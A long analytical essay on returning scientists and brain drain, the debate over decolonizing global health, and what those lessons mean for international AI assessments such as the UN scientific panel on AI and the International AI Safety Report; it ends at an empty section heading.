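They used difference-in-differences, a simpler form of the method used to study free journal access. It compares the change in these colleagues' output with the change among similar scientists over the same years. Fry and Ganguli used two comparison groups. The first had 33,016 scientists in the same fields at African institutions without a returnee, matched by career length and earlier output. Comparing the colleagues with this group removes the effect of a general boom in HIV research. The second had 2,981 scientists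 at the same institutions who worked on other subjects, such as heart disease, which removes the effect of a university improving in every field.

After a trainee returned, colleagues' output rose by about 5 per cent relative to the first group and 15 per cent relative to the second. Papers on HIV and papers with foreign co-authors increased in both comparisons, while papers with the colleague as last author increased only in the second. Policy documents were also more likely to cite colleagues' work. In the first comparison, the yearly chance of such a citation rose by 3.7 percentage points, from an average of about 6 per cent. The increase came from WHO and HIV documents. Citations in documents by African policymakers did not increase.

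Fry's earlier study of the same programme, *Bridging the Gap* (2022), found that the gains went to colleagues who had no existing links to leading institutions abroad. That supports the idea that returnees help by making introductions. Fry and Ganguli draw the same conclusion because only 1 per cent of colleagues wrote a paper with the returnee.

The comparison is credible because the groups' output followed similar trends before the return and the two comparison groups rule out different explanations. But neither group rules out an effect of the partnership behind the training. An American university that trains a Ugandan scientist may also bring grants and joint projects to her home department, which would raise HIV research output there even if she never came back. This would also explain why so few colleagues published with the returnee. A useful test would be whether HIV research output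 also rose in departments that had the same American partner but whose trainee stayed in the United States.

Fry and Ganguli estimate that the programme cost $9,195 per paper. They divide the cost of $80,000 per returnee by 8.7 papers, six by the returnee and 2.7 additional papers by colleagues. This leaves out the cost of trainees who did not come back to publish. If each of those trainees cost the same as a returnee, the figure is about $16,000 per paper. The estimate also assumes that the returnees would have published nothing without the training.

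### Fulbright students who had to go home

Kahn and MacGarvie studied the effect on the returning scientists themselves. The Fulbright programme brings foreign students to American universities on a visa that requires them to spend two years at home before they can settle in the United States. Kahn and MacGarvie matched each of 244 Fulbright PhDs in science and engineering with a foreign student from the same university department who had no such requirement. Where possible, the two students also shared a supervisor and a home region.

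The Fulbright group spent 64 per cent of the years after their doctorates at home, compared with 28 per cent for the others. But the rule lets graduates delay their departure for up to five years, make up the two years from shorter visits, or count a job at the UN or World Bank as time at home. Kahn and MacGarvie found no sign of a return home for 23 per cent of the Fulbright group.

Returning to a poor country harmed research careers. Among PhDs from countries at the 25th percentile of income, Fulbright students, who were required to return home, published half as many papers as similar students without that requirement, and 82 per cent fewer as last author. At the 75th percentile there was no clear difference. Better researchers may receive more American job offers, so in a later study, *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) used the visa requirement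 to estimate the effect of location. They again found a large loss of research output in low-income countries and none in high-income ones. In a 2009 version of the study, the loss was largest for people who would otherwise have been expected to stay in the United States.

The home countries may still have gained. The Fulbright group wrote about 76 per cent more papers with an author (themselves included) based in the home country, and 48 per cent fewer with an author based in the United States. Kahn and MacGarvie (2013), in *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?*, found that scientists in the home country cited each Fulbright paper about twice as often as each comparison-group paper. For low-income countries the ratio was more than three to one, enough to outweigh the Fulbright group's smaller number of papers.

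The main weakness is that students chose whether to apply. David McKenzie argues in the World Bank's *The impact of studying abroad* that people who want to go home are more willing to accept a scholarship that requires them to return. If so, the difference in return rates overstates the effect of the requirement. He would prefer to compare students who narrowly won a Fulbright with those who narrowly missed one. Stephan (2012), in *Comment on "The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation"*, adds that supervisors may invest less in students who bring their own funding, so Fulbright students could leave with weaker research skills and fewer contacts.

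The two groups also came from a different mix of countries. Mexico supplied 93 of the Fulbright PhDs but nine of the others, although Kahn and MacGarvie found that Mexicans differed from comparable Fulbright students on only one of eight measures. Stephan objects more broadly that papers are the wrong measure for a poor country, where a returning scientist may do more good by improving harvests or teaching.

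### Whether emigration is a loss

Economists disagree about whether a country loses when its graduates leave. Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*, reviewed studies that try to identify the causal effects of emigration and concluded that opportunities to emigrate often increase the number of skilled people at home. Much of their best evidence concerns professions other than science, so each part of their argument needs to be checked against evidence on scientists.

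The prospect of a job abroad can encourage people to study. Between 2000 and 2006, about 27,000 Filipino nurses moved to the United States, while the Philippines licensed about 114,000 new ones. Private colleges could expand quickly to meet the demand, but doctoral programmes cannot, because they need experienced supervisors, who may be the people leaving. Indian students also took up computer science when American visas became easier to get. Their case is closer to that of scientists, but it still involves a large industry with jobs at home.

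In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues report that 66 per cent of participants from developing countries in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, wanted to study in the United States and 25 per cent managed to. They estimate that removing barriers such as cost could raise such students' future scientific output by 42 per cent. That would benefit world science, but the students' home countries might gain little.

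Remittances, the money migrants send home, can pay for relatives' schooling and health care. Most of the evidence comes from migrants in general, such as Filipinos and Mexicans working abroad. A scientist's remittances may help her family but are unlikely to equip the laboratory she left.

The claim that researchers have tested most directly on scientists concerns collaboration with emigrants, and the results are mixed. In *Scientific Mobility and Knowledge Networks in High Emigration Countries*, Gibson and McKenzie (2013) surveyed 800 of the 1,808 people they sought who had been top school-leavers in New Zealand, Tonga and Papua New Guinea between 1976 and 2004. Of those surveyed, 202 had been researchers at some point. Because the study started from school records, it was not limited to people who later succeeded.

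New Zealand researchers living abroad had published an average of 5.2 articles in five years, compared with 2.0 for those who had returned and 2.2 for those who had never left. But the active researchers abroad had an average of only 0.8 co-authors in New Zealand. Returnees had 3.8 there and 4.4 in other countries, so they were the main link between researchers in New Zealand and those elsewhere. The results for Tonga and Papua New Guinea showed the same pattern but are based on 17 active researchers.

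According to research that Lyons summarises, inventors in India draw on the work of Indian inventors abroad but draw more on one another's, which suggests that emigration reduces invention in India overall. Batista and colleagues cite one study in which collaboration across borders fell after scientists left the EU's new member states for older ones, and another in which emigration from European countries was followed by more patent applications in those countries.

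The best evidence that emigration benefits the home country is for scientists who return, and it comes from Fry's studies and the Fulbright citations. But that benefit depends on people coming back, and Batista and colleagues report that 91 per cent of Ethiopian-born PhD holders live abroad. They acknowledge that most research covers large middle-income countries, and that poor or unstable ones may fare worse. Emigration is therefore more likely to be a loss where a country has few scientists, few research jobs and little prospect of return.

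### Return rules, grants and posts

Return rules can bring people home. Only 10 per cent of the top school-leavers whom Gibson and McKenzie traced from Papua New Guinea lived abroad, compared with 48 per cent of those from Tonga. They attribute this partly to scholarships that obliged students to return for several years, and McKenzie notes that few seem to have left again. The Fulbright results suggest that such rules harm individual scientists most where research conditions are worst. Host countries may also want to keep the people they train. IFP (2024), a US think tank, argues that the visa rule wastes American research funding by making young scientists leave.

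Re-entry grants give returning scientists money to start work. In the WHO survey, 61 per cent said that such a grant had substantially or fully helped to strengthen clinical research at their institution, and 18 per cent said it had not helped at all. The survey had no comparison group. Forty per cent still named lack of research funding as a problem on their return, and 20 per cent named weak support from their institution. The Fogarty programme combined re-entry money with visa restrictions, formal agreements and careful selection, so we cannot tell from its return rate which of these worked.

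Higher salaries may do less to bring scientists back than one would expect. *The microeconomic determinants of emigration and return migration* (Gibson and McKenzie, 2011) found that family and lifestyle explained return better than income did. However, its sample covered all professions and included New Zealand, where a returning scientist can live well, so the result is weak evidence about a country where a lecturer's salary does not cover the rent.

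The evidence is better for research jobs and grants at home. A study by Ganguli, which she and Fry cite, found that grants to scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed greatly increased their publications and kept more of them in science. According to Lyons, Ganguli noted that such a programme probably needs a place with more trained scientists than its research money can support. Institutions that have just lost American funding are in much the same position. For universities where teaching takes up most of the week, Lyons proposes randomly giving some researchers about $2,100 in cash or teaching assistance and comparing their output with that of equally qualified applicants who weren't selected. An assistant for ten hours a week could more than double a lecturer's research time for three months.

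### Leaving research without leaving the country

Some scientists stay in their home countries but stop doing research. In 2002 a Fogarty survey found that more than 80 per cent of its HIV trainees had returned home, well above the 57 per cent whom Fry and Ganguli could trace through publications. The two figures cover different years, but part of the gap is probably people who went home to jobs in government or international agencies and did not publish.

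The WHO survey found little movement into ministries, which employed eight of the 88 respondents both before and after the fellowship. The number at charities and other non-profit organisations rose from ten to 12. Universities lost six people and hospitals five, while drug companies gained five and international research institutes six. These figures cover only each person's main employer, so they exclude secondary work such as a professor's consulting for aid agencies. Of the 59 fellows who still worked with the organisation that trained them, six said they did so as consultants or advisers.

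A university loses a researcher whether that person moves to a drug company in Europe or to the local health ministry. The country keeps someone who can review an assessment's drafts or question its estimates only in the second case, so tracking studies should report the two kinds of move separately.

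## Arguments for and against decolonizing global health

Training scientists and bringing them home does not change who funds global health research or who chooses its topics. This has been the main complaint of a movement to "decolonize" global health since about 2019. Its supporters think that adding places for people from poorer countries, as the IPCC and many health journals have tried, will not solve the problem unless the institutions change.

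Most writing on decolonizing global health is argument. Stewart, Amsalu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary accounts and future directions for decolonising global health*, reviewed 129 publications and classed 95 as commentary or opinion. They found no agreement on what decolonizing means or where to begin.

### From student protests to official vocabulary

*Why 'elevating country voice' is not decolonizing global health* (Kunnuji, Shawar et al., 2023) traces the movement to Rhodes Must Fall, a 2015 student protest in South Africa that called for a decolonized curriculum. That protest inspired others at Oxford and, in 2018, a student working group at Duke University. Students then held conferences at several universities, and *BMJ Global Health* and *The Lancet* took up the subject. The pandemic added to the anger, particularly after French doctors discussed testing a tuberculosis vaccine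 against COVID-19 in Africa.

The meaning of "decolonization" changed as the word spread. *Global health and the elite capture of decolonization* (Krugman, 2023) identifies the earliest articles in global health journals that defined the idea. The first, from April 2019, was by a Māori scholar who wanted to dismantle racist institutional structures and transfer power to Indigenous communities. The next two, from 2020, were mainly about fairer research partnerships. By 2023, the Johns Hopkins school of public health and the Gates Foundation were using the word for their own reforms, although the movement had criticized institutions like them.

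### Four meanings of decolonizing

People who call for decolonizing may want any of four changes:

| Change | Typical demand | Possible sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer staffing | Seats for people from poorer countries on boards and working groups | Who holds the posts |
| Moving money and decisions | Direct funding of local organisations | Who holds the grants and can alter the plans |
| Recognising other kinds of knowledge | Indigenous research methods and healing alongside biomedicine | Disputed |
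| Ending the aid relationship | Health systems that governments pay for themselves | Share of health spending raised at home |

A health minister may want control over foreign money but not want to pay for traditional healers. Critics of decolonizing global health often attack one of these changes while supporters defend another.

Kunnuji and colleagues interviewed 27 people, many of them connected with a US-funded programme for mothers and children. They distinguish decolonizing from "elevating country voice", an older aim that donors and recipient governments endorsed in Paris in 2005. Elevating country voice covers staffing and some transfer of money, and is meant to make aid work better. Donors can measure it; for example, one donor official said the US programme required its international partners to pass at least 45 per cent of their funds to local organisations. Advocates of decolonizing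 appeal to justice instead, and Kunnuji and colleagues found that these advocates had no clear markers of progress.

### Whether colonial origins matter

The central argument for decolonizing global health is that its institutions descend from colonial medicine, and that former colonial powers and donor countries still hold most of the power. Proponents say this distorts what researchers study and what health programmes do. They argue that adding people from poorer countries to the same institutions will not correct the distortion, so the institutions must change or close.

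Abimbola and Pai (2020) argue in *Will global health survive its decolonisation?* that the field began by helping Europeans to colonise other countries, and that it kept its colonial structures as it became tropical medicine and then international health. In *Colonialism, malaria, and the decolonization of global health*, Bump and Aniebo (2022) make a similar case from the history of malaria. Hussain, Sadigh and colleagues (2023) add in *Colonization and decolonization of global health* that colonial powers promoted medical advances when diseases affected their own people, and helped local people only when it served the colony.

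In *Powerful ideas?*, Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle (2022) reply that an institution's origins do not explain its present faults. If a field once served colonial rule and now tries to reduce gaps in health, that may be evidence of progress. They also warn that misdiagnosing the cause of these faults leads to the wrong remedy.

In *Against Decolonisation*, the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) objects to the concept itself. He accepts the word's original meaning, a colony becoming self-governing, but rejects a newer sense in which former colonies must give up anything with a trace of the colonial past. He lists medicine among the fields where this newer sense has spread. He wants scholars to ask, before they decolonize something, whether colonialism produced it, what kind of colonialism was involved, whether people chose to keep it after independence, and whether its origin still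 matters. His examples include jùjú, a Yoruba popular music that uses electric guitars and accordions. Foreign instruments do not make it less Yoruba, and in his view, treating such borrowing as a sign of continuing colonial rule denies that Africans can judge what is useful to them. The same reasoning would apply to a Ghanaian hospital that practises biomedicine.

Supporters use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that began under colonialism and outlasted it, but using the term does not prove that these patterns exist. Some evidence supports the claim. Climate research on most former British colonies in Africa is better funded, for example, although shared language and university ties may explain this. But the United States became a dominant donor without a large African empire, and China has recently become a major contributor of health aid. Colonial history probably helps to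 explain which countries work together, but wealth better explains who controls the money. The rest of the supporters' argument does not depend on this history, because anyone can check who holds power now.

### Donors, national elites and companies

Funders still give most of their money to institutions in rich countries. According to figures collected in *Rewriting the byline* (Ghimire, 2025), 73 per cent of Wellcome's grants support work based in Britain, and Northern institutions hold an estimated 88 per cent of the Gates Foundation's grants. Low-income countries received 0.2 per cent of the world's health research grants. Donors also provided over 40 per cent of health spending in nine sub-Saharan countries, according to research that Kunnuji and colleagues cite. Even Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle agree that decision-making power needs redistributing.

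Other critics think the movement examines too few sources of power. McCoy, Kapilashrami and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an agenda for the decolonization of global health*, want it to address companies and financial interests that extract wealth across borders. Sharma and Sam-Agudu (2025), writing from India and West Africa in *Decolonising global health in the Global South by the Global South*, say that the Global South's own part in maintaining colonial patterns receives little attention. In letters that *The Lancet* printed with Abimbola and Pai's reply, Keerti Gedela pointed to oppression within poorer countries, and Pascale Allotey and Daniel Reidpath pointed to cronyism, tribalism, poor governance and patriarchy.

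This can affect who speaks for a country. Some of the people Kunnuji and colleagues interviewed said that organisers invited their friends to represent poorer countries, or used the same few people repeatedly. Some of these representatives put their own interests first.

Abimbola and Pai said they completely agreed with the letters. Their original article had already mentioned class, caste and inequality within countries. They added that researchers in poorer countries should call out parachute research and set up their own leading journals. But this reply makes Táíwò's objection harder to answer. Abimbola and Pai define decolonizing global health as removing "all forms of supremacy" from it. Táíwò complains that such definitions equate decolonization with human emancipation, which no society is near achieving. A narrower goal, such as letting a health ministry refuse a donor's project, is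 achievable but could leave a local elite in charge. Supporters could avoid some of this difficulty by arguing for each reform under its own name, since, as Táíwò says, many of them do not need the word "decolonizing".

### Who leads the debate

Northern universities also dominate the literature on decolonizing global health. Ghimire cites an analysis of 197 publications on the subject and on research partnerships, of which 70 per cent had authors only from high-income countries and 7.6 per cent only from poorer ones. Abimbola was working in Sydney and Pai in Montreal when they wrote their article.

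Some of the people the movement hopes to help are unconvinced. An African government official told Kunnuji and colleagues that its advocates were "not in the kitchen and they talk a lot about cooking". Another interviewee thought people might care more about reducing corruption and knowing how money was spent.

Krugman argues that powerful institutions have adopted the word through "elite capture", in which elites take over a radical idea, weaken it and use it for their own benefit. (He takes the term from a philosopher who has the same name as Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, the critic of decolonization.) Pai, Bandara and Kyobutungi, in *Shifting power in global health will require leadership by the Global South*, support the movement but concede that it is prone to elite capture.

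The North's dominance of the debate is an example of the imbalance that supporters describe, so it does not refute their argument. The dominance may also be smaller than it looks, because Stewart and colleagues included only papers in English. It is a stronger objection to claims about what people in poorer countries want. A movement that asks donors to follow local priorities has to accept that those priorities may be reliable drug supplies or honest accounts.

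### Epistemic injustice and standards of evidence

People interviewed by Kunnuji and colleagues described how donors' power distorts health work. They said funders wanted quick results and required complicated applications, so experienced Northern organisations kept winning the money. One donor official recalled the first meeting of a working group with no members from partner countries. Another said that poorer countries had been asking for at least ten years to make their own vaccines and had been told it was impossible. These accounts make distortion plausible but cannot show how much it affects health.

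Supporters often describe part of the problem as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Ghimire applies two forms of it to global health. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give someone less credibility than she deserves, as when a reviewer trusts a sound study less because its authors work in Malawi. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack shared concepts to make sense of an experience. For example, nurses might struggle to explain a problem their colleagues have no name for.

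Researchers can test for testimonial injustice. The experiments on abstracts and anonymous review suggest that prejudice about origin affects some decisions. The size of the effect varies, and nobody has shown that this prejudice explains most of the imbalance in global health.

The preprint *Decolonising Epistemic Injustice in Global Health* argues that people who use the idea of epistemic injustice tend to confuse respect for a person with a reason to believe her. This encourages them to give competing claims equal credibility whatever the evidence, which is dangerous in a field where mistakes can harm patients. Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle accept that global health undervalues local expertise, but reject the claim that Westerners and other people have separate ways of knowing. They think this claim demeans scientists in poorer countries by casting doubt on their technical expertise.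 They also say that some governments attacked Western knowledge during the pandemic to avoid criticism of ineffective policies.

Sarfo and Owusuaa (2026) reply in *Repositioning Global Health* that decolonizing does not mean rejecting Western medicine. Abimbola and Pai object to ranking statistical and biomedical research above political science and anthropology, and argue that the pandemic showed the need for all of these fields. This is a reasonable answer to the charge, since an anthropologist who studies why parents refuse a vaccine still has to support her conclusions. Fricker's idea also assumes that a speaker deserves a certain level of credibility, so applying it properly requires judging the evidence.

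But some supporters go further. Stewart and colleagues did not exclude any paper for poor quality, partly because they feared that a standard assessment might reproduce the biases the movement opposes. That does little harm in a survey of opinions, but applying the same reasoning to drug trials would leave doctors unable to tell which treatments work. It makes more sense to widen the range of people who propose questions and explanations, and then test the answers by standards that everyone can inspect, as the studies of mosquito netting for hernia repair did.

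### Whether adding people is enough

Abimbola and Pai want new participants to be able to change the agenda, because "what is on the table is as important as who is around the table". In *Decolonising Global (Public) Health*, Affun-Adegbulu and Adegbulu (2020) also think representation is too narrow an aim. In *Decolonising global health*, Büyüm, Kenney and colleagues (2020), five early-career practitioners, argue that the present system upholds the "white saviour" and call for changes in research, policy and practice. One advocate told Kunnuji and colleagues that the answer might be to "abolish global health" and start again.

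Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle think such demands ignore past progress and make gradual reform look pointless. They argue that rich countries will keep supplying most of the money, so reform needs broad coalitions that include people in those countries.

Evidence from global assessments supports a moderate version of the movement's claim. The Global Burden of Disease study's many collaborators have little control over its model, while academics on IPCC author teams may help their governments' comments succeed. Adding people to these assessments can therefore matter, but probably not much if they have no control over methods or budgets.

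Argument alone can settle some of the dispute. For example, an institution's colonial origin does not prove that it is flawed today. Argument can also support the claim that people may be entitled to run their own health system even if a foreign agency would run it better, which death rates could not refute. But supporters who predict that decolonizing will improve health need data. *Progress and challenges in decolonizing global health research partnerships* (2026) found 22 papers that reported progress in awareness, leadership and initiatives for equity. Those are changes in the partnerships, and patients' health may not have improved. Donors could learn more by funding local organisations directly in some districts before others, in random order, and comparing the districts on the services people receive and who sets the priorities.

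### The Accra proposals

African governments have begun to propose changes of their own. In 2025 Ghana's president, John Mahama, responded to US aid cuts by convening African leaders, and their meeting led to an initiative called the Accra Reset. Its 23-member panel published *A Sovereign Future for Health* in September 2026. The Accra Reset calls for "practical sovereignty", meaning that countries should own the decisions, the financing framework and the data they need to govern their health systems. Mahama writes in the report's foreword that this is not a call to abandon international cooperation.

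Under the Accra Reset plan, each country would have a single agreement with its foreign partners, led by its ministries of health, finance and planning. *Accra Reset's Plan For Health Sovereignty Includes Closing Some Global Health Bodies* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the panel wants immediate reform of five large funding bodies, including the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi. The panel also questions the need for separate bodies such as UNAIDS. Any institution that closes would wind down over five to ten years, after agreement on who takes over its work. WHO would continue to set standards.

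The plan would move money and decisions much further than most journal or university reforms, but it doesn't reject the field's institutions because of their origins. Two of the panel's four co-chairs work at European schools of tropical medicine, a field that Abimbola and Pai describe as one of global health's colonial forms. Someone who wants to remove every colonial inheritance would see a contradiction here, but Táíwò would not, because he asks what people choose to do with that inheritance.

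National control could still leave power with a small elite. The panel recommends an independent accountability mechanism, and Mahama has said that sovereignty requires accountable government as well as a transfer of power. Menson (2026), who works on health finance for the ONE Campaign, was skeptical of a separate African Union health summit in Accra. "We have become very good at saying the right things," he wrote in *After Accra, Africa's Health Sovereignty Needs Receipts*. He wants evidence that governments have released the money and that services work.

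### Whether aid cuts have helped

The aid cuts gave African leaders a strong reason to act and weakened donors' ability to dictate terms. But supporters of decolonizing wanted poorer countries to control health resources, and the cuts removed many of those resources. The Accra panel reports that external health finance for Africa fell by almost 70 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and that many countries' budgets cannot adjust that quickly. The panel's plan gives institutions years to hand over their work.

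Donors also still decide how to spend the remaining money. *The intergenerational legacies of research disinvestment, aid retrenchment and transactional compacts* describes how Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research froze proposals under consideration in 2025, then announced that it would focus solely on infectious diseases in Africa and South Asia. Researchers in those regions who wanted to study cancer or mental health lost a possible source of funding and still had no say in the decision.

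Most commentators have not responded to the US aid cuts by rethinking the global health system. *Building reparative futures demands a reckoning with the crisis form* (2026) examines responses to the cuts and the US withdrawal from WHO, and finds that most treated these events as a crisis requiring renewed Western leadership. African self-reliance was one of five themes in the responses.

So far the cuts have probably done the movement's aims more harm than good, because they have weakened the institutions that would have to take over from donors. That could change if governments replace the lost money and use it for their own priorities. Health budgets and records of ministry spending over the next few years will be better evidence of whether they do so than summit declarations.

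## Which lessons carry over to international assessments of AI risk

Governments now want global assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) too, although few are much involved in developing AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022 and more than spoke about climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Yet the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions about how to govern AI. It also reports that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

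### The two main assessments

Britain commissioned the first of these assessments after hosting an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, according to the British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. It covers the safety of advanced AI systems. The UN, the EU, the OECD and the 30 countries invited to the summit nominate people to a panel that advises Bengio on the content. According to the *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, these nominees also promote the findings at home.

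The General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as its risks, but not military uses. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General picked 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and the Assembly appointed them. They first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) describes it as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027. That report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* web page.

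The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries.

### Citizenship, workplace and training

The UN panel is limited to two members of any nationality, and its 40 members come from 37 countries. Twenty-three members are citizens of Global South countries under the geographical definition that Carbon Brief uses for IPCC authors, if Israel and Türkiye count as Asian. Judging by the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, 14 of those 23 work in the South, assuming that the two whose biographies name no employer work in their home countries. Another six have their main post in Europe or North America.

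The other three are hard to classify. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan works for PATH, a health charity based in Seattle. Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs a company whose location is not in her biography.

| Measure | UN panel on AI | IPCC authors for AR7 |
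|---|---|---|
| People chosen | 40 | 664 |
| Share of applicants or nominees chosen | Under 2% | 18% |
| Citizens of a Global South country | 58% | 50% |
| Working in the Global South | 35–43% | 42% |
| Working at US institutions | At least 18% | 8% |

The UN panel therefore has a larger share of people from the Global South than AR7 by citizenship, but about the same share or a smaller one by workplace. One person makes up 2.5 per cent of the panel, so small differences mean little. The American share is harder to dismiss, because at least seven members work at US institutions although the panel has only two US citizens, the maximum, and a limit on nationality cannot prevent this.

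Half of the eight African members work in Europe or North America. Only two, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala, have their main post at an African university. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, works for Microsoft in Kenya.

Only six biographies say where the member studied. Of the four from the Global South, three studied in the United States or Britain and one in China. This sample is too small to establish a pattern, though it resembles what Corbera and colleagues found among IPCC authors.

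The Safety Report's suggested citation credits 93 people without giving their countries. Thirty-two consecutive names, including the Brazilian, Canadian and Chilean nominees, are probably the advisory panel. Brazil's nominee works at the University of São Paulo, and Canada's is the government's chief science adviser. Governments may tend to nominate people who work in their own country, whereas an open call also reaches emigrants.

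The two assessments share some of their experts. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and Bengio and colleagues credit three other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. They also credit an "A. Gill", who is probably Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. In global health, the UN's separate estimates of deaths among older children helped expose a probable error in the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD).

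### Disputes over the UN panel

The Assembly created the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on its members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a US diplomat saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

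Governments had already argued over how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and play a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, so his account comes from one side of the dispute.

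Governments can complain about the AI panel's text only after publication. This protects the panel from political editing, but it also removes the power that Southern governments used most effectively in the IPCC. In 1995, they could object to the unequal values placed on human lives because the summary needed their approval.

The founding resolution also left out rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply them. Oweke says governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, yet that office now coordinates it.

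The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and other help. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel gives no amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum is not an opponent of the idea of a panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason for disclosure, but they do not establish that a donor influenced any finding.

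### Balanced author lists

IPCC authors are more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they work, so balancing author lists across countries may affect the text. The UN's AI panel apparently has no round of government comments, so balancing its author list would not affect the text in this way. The International AI Safety Report comes closer to the IPCC because government nominees advise on its content, but only 30 countries have a nominee.

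A balanced list might also persuade governments to accept the findings. Russia, China and many developing countries voted for the panel's members, and Mexico praised the "solid balance" among them. This is some evidence that balance helped the members get appointed, though governments had not yet seen any findings. Balance did not persuade the United States, which has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The United States rejects the UN's role in AI, and having two Americans on the panel gives it little reason to change its mind.

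A wider group may also know of evidence that others miss. The preliminary report gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia: machine translation turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The panel has an Ethiopian member, but he may have had no part in that passage. Publishing drafts, as the IPCC does, would let researchers check whether he did.

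For AI, selectors should consider employers as well as countries. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big US technology companies. They are citizens of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so a count by nationality would not show their ties to US companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group, as well as separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. A cap keeps some inside knowledge in the groups while limiting industry's influence.

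### Paid support for authors

The IPCC's travel fund pays for authors to attend meetings but not for their working time. Lack of time is probably an even bigger problem for the UN panel, whose members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in about three months, while most also had demanding jobs. A senior lecturer at Makerere University probably has less help with reading and drafting than a research director at Meta.

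The panel's members share three editors from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. This is an advantage over the IPCC, where a support unit is usually based at the institution of the co-chair from a rich country. But shared editors may give most of their time to whoever sends the most text. Assistants assigned to particular members, like the chapter scientists Wellcome funds for AR7, would avoid this. Members also need reliable internet connections to work online, since poor ones cut off some IPCC authors during the pandemic.

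Governments also need staff and money to use the results, and paying authors would not provide either. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next meeting where the panel presents its findings (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

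### Local data and testing

A shortage of local data prevented a firm finding about the Lake Kivu floods and probably distorted the GBD's estimates for Papua New Guinea. AI has a similar problem, because developers train and test models in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. According to the United Nations report, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A safeguard might also miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

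Building the most capable AI models requires computing power and access to models, not field sites, but testing a medical chatbot in Tigrinya also requires doctors who speak Tigrinya. The effects of AI also depend on local institutions. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A labour ministry in Nairobi could not predict the effects in Kenya from either result.

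Evidence of AI's benefits is just as dependent on local conditions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening prevented blindness where clinics could provide follow-up treatment. The same software might achieve little in a district with no eye surgeon.

Local testing could produce results much faster than a new weather station, because a useful test does not require decades of records. But it needs more upkeep, because the test has to be rerun on every new model, and a model may have memorised the answers if they were in its training data. A single grant for a dataset would not be enough, since institutions need permanent staff and private test questions.

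Some of this capacity already exists outside the West. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a set of safety tests from a Beijing institute and a risk framework from a Shanghai laboratory. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, an African language technology network. China has far more money and computing power than most countries without such institutions, so Chinese tests do not make up for the shortage in Africa.

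### Outside analysts and evidence held by companies

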